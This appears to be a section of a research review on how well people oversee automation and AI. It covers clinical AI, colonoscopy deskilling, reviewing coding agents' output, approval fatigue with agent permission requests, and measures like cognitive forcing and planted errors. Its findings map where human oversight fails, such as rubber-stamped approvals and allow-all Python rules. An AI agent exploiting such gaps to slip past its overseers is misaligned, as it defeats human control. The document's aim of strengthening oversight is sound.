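Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore looked for the effect among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

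Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the automation in this experiment, which guided the crews through test procedures, had never failed. The fault was in a valve in the plant. An aid that works should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result does not contradict the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness measure asked which readings were important, whereas people taking over need to know the readings' current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did fit the lumberjack effect. This is a good defence, but it leaves the effect unproven among experts in complex plants, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

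Two later experiments in simulated air traffic control gave conflicting results. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students using software that either highlighted aircraft on converging paths or resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting resolved these missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

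But *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, in which the software failed only once, found the opposite. The share of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting alone than with automatic resolution alone. The students in the other experiment may have learned from repeated failures to look beyond the highlighted aircraft. Letting people choose the action offers little protection if they only consider the cases the machine flags.

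### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A gradual decline in an AI's performance is less noticeable than an autopilot disconnecting with an alarm. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 48 participants would catch such a decline while listening to hearts. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 physicians in their first years of practice and 11 physicians with more experience.

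Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an image of each recording on display. The experimenters said the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers so that it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was broken.

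Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half first gave their own answer and could then change it, a form of cognitive forcing that the experimenters expected to help.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, although they would have scored 90% by copying the AI. In the last block they were right 58% of the time, which was far better than the AI but worse than people did unaided. The unaided figure comes from the half of participants who answered before consulting the AI. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so they could still do the task, but from the second block onward, consulting the AI made their answers worse.

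The AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy there equals the share of its errors that people caught. This was 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who answered first. The gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence that answering first did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the drop in reliability.

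Participants lost confidence in themselves as well as trust in the AI. On five-point scales, their confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 between the first and last blocks, and their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Self-confidence fell sooner. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers was significantly lower by the third block, while trust was significantly lower only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt their own judgement before they doubted the AI.

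This doubt can be reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and makes errors that are independent of the AI's. When the two disagree, the physician should expect the AI to be right eight times as often (0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24, against 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03). But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the physician is right twice as often as the AI when they disagree (0.30 against 0.15).

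But the physician's main clue to the drop is that they disagree with the AI in four or five cases out of ten, when they would have expected about three. They could easily blame the difference on a few difficult patients or a bad day.

Schlicker and colleagues present their explanation as tentative. Participants rated their confidence after every sound but their trust only after every fifth, so a change in trust may have been harder to detect. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because unaided accuracy stayed steady.

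The mismatched sound and image appeared only in the block where the AI was always wrong, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the AI's errors. A real AI may also fail more slowly or erratically, and a physician in a clinic could examine the patient further. But a clinic also adds time pressure and competing demands, which make failures easier to miss.

### Deskilling

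Forty heart sounds are too few to weaken a skill, but months of work with an AI might. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how physicians at four Polish centres performed without the AI before and after the centres began using it routinely.

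Sánchez reports that in the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they did 648 colonoscopies without the AI and found adenomas in 145 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69).

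The study compared two periods without randomly assigning endoscopists to use AI, so differences in patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some of the decline. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the data ran from September 2021 to March 2022. The study therefore roughly compared an autumn with a winter during the Covid pandemic, when the mix of patients may have been changing.

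Even if the AI caused the decline, the endoscopists may have changed their habits without losing any ability. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite an experiment in which physicians moved their eyes less when an AI was marking growths. A physician used to waiting for the marks might search less thoroughly when there are none, but might recover quickly once the AI is gone.

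Pedersen and colleagues' own trial supports this possibility. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

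The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists while they used it, but their performance at the end was almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34, after adjusting for differences between individual endoscopists). Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting change.

The experienced endoscopists did not change significantly either (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). A decline as large as the one in the Polish study would fall outside that interval, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

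Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore fade once endoscopists stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also have paid the AI little attention, since it did not improve their results, and so had little reason to change how they searched.

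Bainbridge's operators, like pilots at cruising altitude, had stopped doing the task by hand. Neither study tests her premise in its strongest form, because the endoscopists kept handling the instrument and looking at the bowel throughout.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called the result reassuring. But endoscopists may improve over three years of practice anyway, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

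## Reviewing and approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands, and writes and tests programs, often over dozens of steps. A programmer who hands it a task may see almost nothing until it has finished, whereas an endoscopist who uses AI still looks at the bowel throughout the examination. Programmers adopted agents early, so most of the evidence about supervising them comes from software development.

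People supervise a coding agent in two main ways. They can approve its actions one at a time, when it pauses for permission to run a command or change a file. They can also review the finished code, often as a pull request (a set of proposed changes that a colleague examines before they become part of the shared program).

Approving an AI agent's actions and reviewing its work both differ from judging a single diagnosis. An agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day. Its finished work tends to look right because it has often run the code and fixed whatever visibly failed. The reviewer did not write the code and may have seen little of how the agent produced it.

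The agent also writes faster than people can read. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

People are also giving AI agents longer tasks. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, requests to the company's coding agent, Codex, for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, while the number of users rose fivefold. The average user therefore made about twice as many such requests.

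### Thirty-six programmers and a plausible agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review an agent's finished code. Thirty-six participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote the code, and participants then had to run a set of automatic checks.

In each round, the agent's code was correct for one of three tasks. For another, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. For the third, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The experimenters had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

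One task was to add up the charges on members' bills and subtract any refunds. The version with a silent defect ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, a catch rate of 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

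In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had caught the defect. A manager who asked these programmers how sure they were would have learned very little about whether the code worked.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference does not prove that slower review catches more defects, because anyone who found a defect then had to spend time fixing it.

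A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. This would fit learned carelessness, but the evidence is weak. The 11 cases came from six people, and one more catch would have doubled the rate. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 41%.

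### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can record, such as reading the code, running a test or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether people found and fixed the defect in the agent's work.

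The three often did not occur together. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks but still missed most of the defects. The 43 misses break down as follows.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
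| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A company that recorded only whether its programmers did extra checks would have counted 37 of these 43 misses as diligent reviews. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made a similar mistake when they checked the ship's position every hour against the receiver that was giving them wrong positions. Asking an agent to check its own code can fail for the same reason.

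Judging people by their activity can also make careful ones look idle. When participants caught a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% when they missed one.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness indicated whether they had caught a defect better than their confidence did, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught it. Finding a defect may itself make people feel they were thorough.

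After the first round, participants saw how their code had performed, and in the second round their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks no more often than before, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and the results had also alerted them to hidden defects. A working programmer may wait months for such feedback, or never get it.

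### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate is that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The researchers could not tell how much of the remaining increase was due to AI.

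The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the average grew in the same proportion, each reviewer had about three and a half times as many lines to review. The company coped mainly by having software do the reviews.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
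|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automatic reviewer | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, because engineers would probably have reverted more changes if AI had introduced many faults that immediately broke the product.

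But a reversion happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and undoes it instead of writing a correction. Code that ignores refunds might run for months before a customer complains. When fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer faults. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They regard the flat reversion rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain.

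The reversion rate also doesn't show whether the lost human reviews had been useful. The automatic reviewers may have replaced them well, or the human reviews may never have caught many serious faults.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Throughout the study period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

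Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same category in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents do not explain all of the shortfall.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show fatigue, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but they may often do so because they want the work done differently.

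In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. OpenAI attributes such approvals to lack of expertise, fatigue or both. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk.

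People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which they supervised 18 agent actions over a simulated day. Those who judged actions one at a time approved 40.3% of the ones that went beyond the agent's task and stopped the rest. The shorter series of requests may have helped, or the oversteps may have been easier to spot.

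In surveys, many users admit to skimming agents' permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about these requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges.

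Careful code review does not make up for approving an agent's actions carelessly, because an agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

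Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. For most types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

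By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can run other programs. OpenAI found the same habit in a sizeable minority of users in its internal traffic.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

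Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies design agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper, and the evidence for its main claims varies in strength.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim about overload has the most support. A person using an agent to get work done also has to follow its plans, commands and reasoning, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval then becomes a habit. The surveys and the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers fit this argument.

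Mitchell and colleagues also claim that people who delegate work lose the skills they need to judge it, which is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents, and that beginners may never acquire those skills. They cite studies of deskilling, and one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent, and the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether skills fade. Direct evidence would be a fall in the share of errors that the same reviewers catch over months of supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no such measurement.

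Mitchell and colleagues' third claim is that weak oversight and training could form a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could produce agents whose plans are easy to skim and hard to question, which would weaken oversight further. They cite evidence that people prefer chatbots that flatter them, but no evidence that a coding agent has changed in this way.

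They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than authorising one step in a plan still in progress, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They also cite people's reports of struggling to stay engaged, which show that supervising agents is tedious, but not that it has reduced anyone's ability. In Dissanayake and colleagues' second round, participants reviewed better after seeing their results, which gives the objection some support, though their confidence was no better calibrated.

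A tired reviewer needs fewer requests or a break, but one whose skills have declined needs practice at doing the work.

### From approving steps to monitoring

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

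The rise in interruptions is only modest evidence of active monitoring. A person who approves each step has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions are the people who liked the agent enough to keep using it. The Decoder interpreted the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

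About 32% of users' interruptions gave the agent missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore does not show whether a user would stop a dangerous action in time.

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they still received, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did. Experienced users check individual actions less, and many replace some of that checking with monitoring, but nobody has shown that the monitoring catches as much.

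Moving to monitoring can still be a sensible way to delegate. By the checking inequality, an approval that is unlikely to catch an error is rarely worth the interruption. If a person spends five seconds approving each of an agent's 200 actions, the approvals take about 17 minutes. In the same time, the person could spend 100 seconds on each of the 10 riskiest actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface were irreversible, so most mistakes can be undone if someone notices them.

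This approach depends on selecting the right actions. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. If either the check or the testers could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check would block harmless ones.

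Anthropic published this experiment when it made the automatic check the default in Claude Code. Both Anthropic and Amazon have a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, argues that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions soon do it badly. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports that Brandwine would rather hold a named person responsible for everything an agent does. Hembree notes the commercial motive but accepts that the problem is real.

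Monitoring is easiest to justify when mistakes are reversible and easy to see. The person watching has no reason to interrupt if a defect doesn't show, and long stretches without trouble can lead anyone to stop watching, as the Uber operator did. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, while in some other fields checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

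Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. They are more likely to review carefully if they have not just approved many harmless commands.

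## Measures meant to keep people engaged

Designers can protect people's attention by not asking them to review harmless requests. They have also tried making people think before they see the AI's answer, giving them explanations or confidence scores, training them, occasionally having them do the task themselves, and planting errors for them to find. A reviewer has to look at the evidence, weigh it correctly and be willing to override the AI, and a measure that helps with one of these steps may not help with the others.

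Some measures make people reject more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. This raises the catch rate (the share of wrong advice people reject) but lowers the keep rate (the share of correct advice they accept). When the AI is usually right, a small fall in the keep rate can cancel the benefit of a large rise in the catch rate.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves instead of letting the AI's answer replace their own search for evidence. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked online workers to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by choosing one ingredient to remove and another to replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Cognitive forcing required participants to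 answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for the ingredient to remove, from 199 people, were as follows.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people without AI did far better on the same questions. Forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing lowered the keep rate from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain from the higher catch rate. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly.

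Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose designs by user satisfaction might pick one that lets more errors through. Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, but their evidence for this is mixed. When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, forcing raised these people's catch rate from 8% to 29%, but it also raised the rate among the other participants from 9% to 26%.

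Later results have been less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound study either.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either seeing the AI's opinion first or answering first and then revising. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was not significant.

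The AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about catching an AI's mistakes. Answering first also created an unexpected problem, because physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. Judging by the transcripts, these answers seemed to influence its supposedly independent analysis, which would make that analysis a poor check on their own.

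Answering first may still be worth the time for other reasons. It gives a hospital a record of what its physicians would have decided alone, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help preserve their diagnostic skills.

Forcing questions have also had little success when people review the plans that AI systems propose before starting work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before their final judgement, some had to identify a plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

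Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But it did significantly better only than the what-if question, and neither did significantly better than no question. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, participants who had to identify assumptions were less likely to judge the AI's work accurately than those who were asked no question (odds ratio 0.45). Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although the group that answered it missed the most errors.

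### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people weigh an AI's advice, but they can be persuasive even when the advice is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

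On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. The totals were similar because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The law questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, though, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, so they do not always make errors more convincing.

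Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations help when they make checking easier. They gave people mazes with four possible exits and an AI that picked the right exit 80% of the time. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the AI highlights its path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In terms of the checking inequality, the highlighted path reduces the effort of a check and raises its chance of catching an error. The same path written out as "left, up, right" is much harder to check.

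*AI Watchdog* reports five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The researchers designed the mazes so that every wrong path went through a wall. A medical AI that misreads a scan may give a coherent argument with no such visible flaw, and checking it may take as much work as reading the scan again.

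That may be why explanations helped so little in a 2023 trial with clinicians. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about 9 points with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The explanations therefore prevented only about a fifth of the loss in accuracy.

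The format of an explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from text and images. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
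|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists spotting errors in it more easily. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, since radiologists followed wrong advice just as often when it came with reasoning as when it came with almost none. It is clearer that the ranked list did harm, perhaps because its five possibilities looked complete and discouraged radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

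GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which could explain part of that format's advantage. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. It was not statistically significant in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, but limiting the analysis to these cases also removed those where GPT-4's help differed most. Step-by-step answers also took longer to read, since they were about three times as long as those with little or no explanation.

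### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Confidence scores are meant to help people decide which outputs to check. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI misjudged 8 of the 50 beer reviews, and 7 of these errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A person who checked only those 25 could catch seven of the eight errors with half the work. The AI made the eighth error with high confidence, so anyone who used the scores to decide what to check would probably have accepted it.

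This only works if the confidence scores are well calibrated, so that answers with a score of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The AI's original scores were not well calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them. A hospital would have to repeat the correction as its patients or software changed.

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. But everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the confidence scores contributed. In the meal experiment, telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no significant difference.

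Doubting an answer is also not enough to correct it. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues showed some participants an argument for each of its top two choices. These participants agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Training, warnings and a traffic light

Training and warnings are meant to make people more willing to check a machine and override it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Consistent with this, people still missed errors after a warning in the original complacency experiment and after a course in the earlier trial with AI-trained physicians.

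Specific information can help people more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because a general warning doesn't help them identify which outputs are wrong. For example, it helped people to know in advance when the air traffic software would be less reliable, and it helped programmers to see how their earlier code had performed.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated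 each rating by averaging those from three language models from different families.

Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the nudged group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light may have worked by giving physicians a second opinion, without making them think harder. That would still be useful, but physicians would then depend on the models behind the light. If those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis. Using them also means paying for three more assessments of every case.

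### Handing the task back

Handing a task back to people at intervals is meant to preserve their skill and their understanding of the situation, as Bainbridge suggested, but the switching itself might disrupt their work. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1992 with 24 young adults, using the same joystick, gauge and fuel tasks as in their complacency experiment. Eighteen participants worked by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, and then worked by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. The other six had no automation, for comparison.

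People performed about as well after the automated period as before it, so the experiment found no lasting harm from switching, although with six people in each group it could have missed a small effect. Automating one task helped people with some of the others, but this benefit faded with practice. The experiment does not show whether handing a task back helps people catch failures, because no group had continuous automation for comparison.

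Handing the task back also means giving up the machine's help for a while. In the earlier stethoscope example, a physician working alone missed 20 of 100 patients with valve disease, while an inattentive physician with the software missed 13. If the inattentive physician examined every tenth patient without the software, expected misses would rise from 13 to 13.7. The practice would offset this increase if it reduced misses among the other 90 patients from 11.7 to 11. A fixed schedule is simple to run, whereas a machine that timed the handovers itself would need a model of the person's attention.

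### Planting errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was not real. Planted errors like these are meant to keep people looking when real failures are rare, and they also show how many errors people catch. Anthropic tested users of its coding agent this way by planting a dangerous command.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 10 wrong, and the hospital adds 40 more scans with planted errors. This raises the share of scans with errors from 1% to about 4.8% (50 of 1,040). If the reviewers catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%.

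The hospital can use this rate to estimate how many errors it has missed. If the reviewers also find 7 real errors, the best estimate of the total is 7 divided by 0.7, or 10, which leaves 3 undetected. A catch rate anywhere from 55% to 82% would imply a total of about 9 to 13, and the real range is wider because chance also affects how many real errors the reviewers find. Without planted errors, the hospital would know about the 7 errors but couldn't estimate how many others there were.

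At three minutes a scan, the 40 extra scans take two hours to review, on top of 50 hours for the other 1,000. If the planted errors raised the catch rate from 50% to 70%, the reviewers would find two more real errors, one for each extra hour of work. Measuring a catch rate of 70% to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 planted errors and 16 hours of review. A hospital could spread these over several months, provided the catch rate stayed steady.

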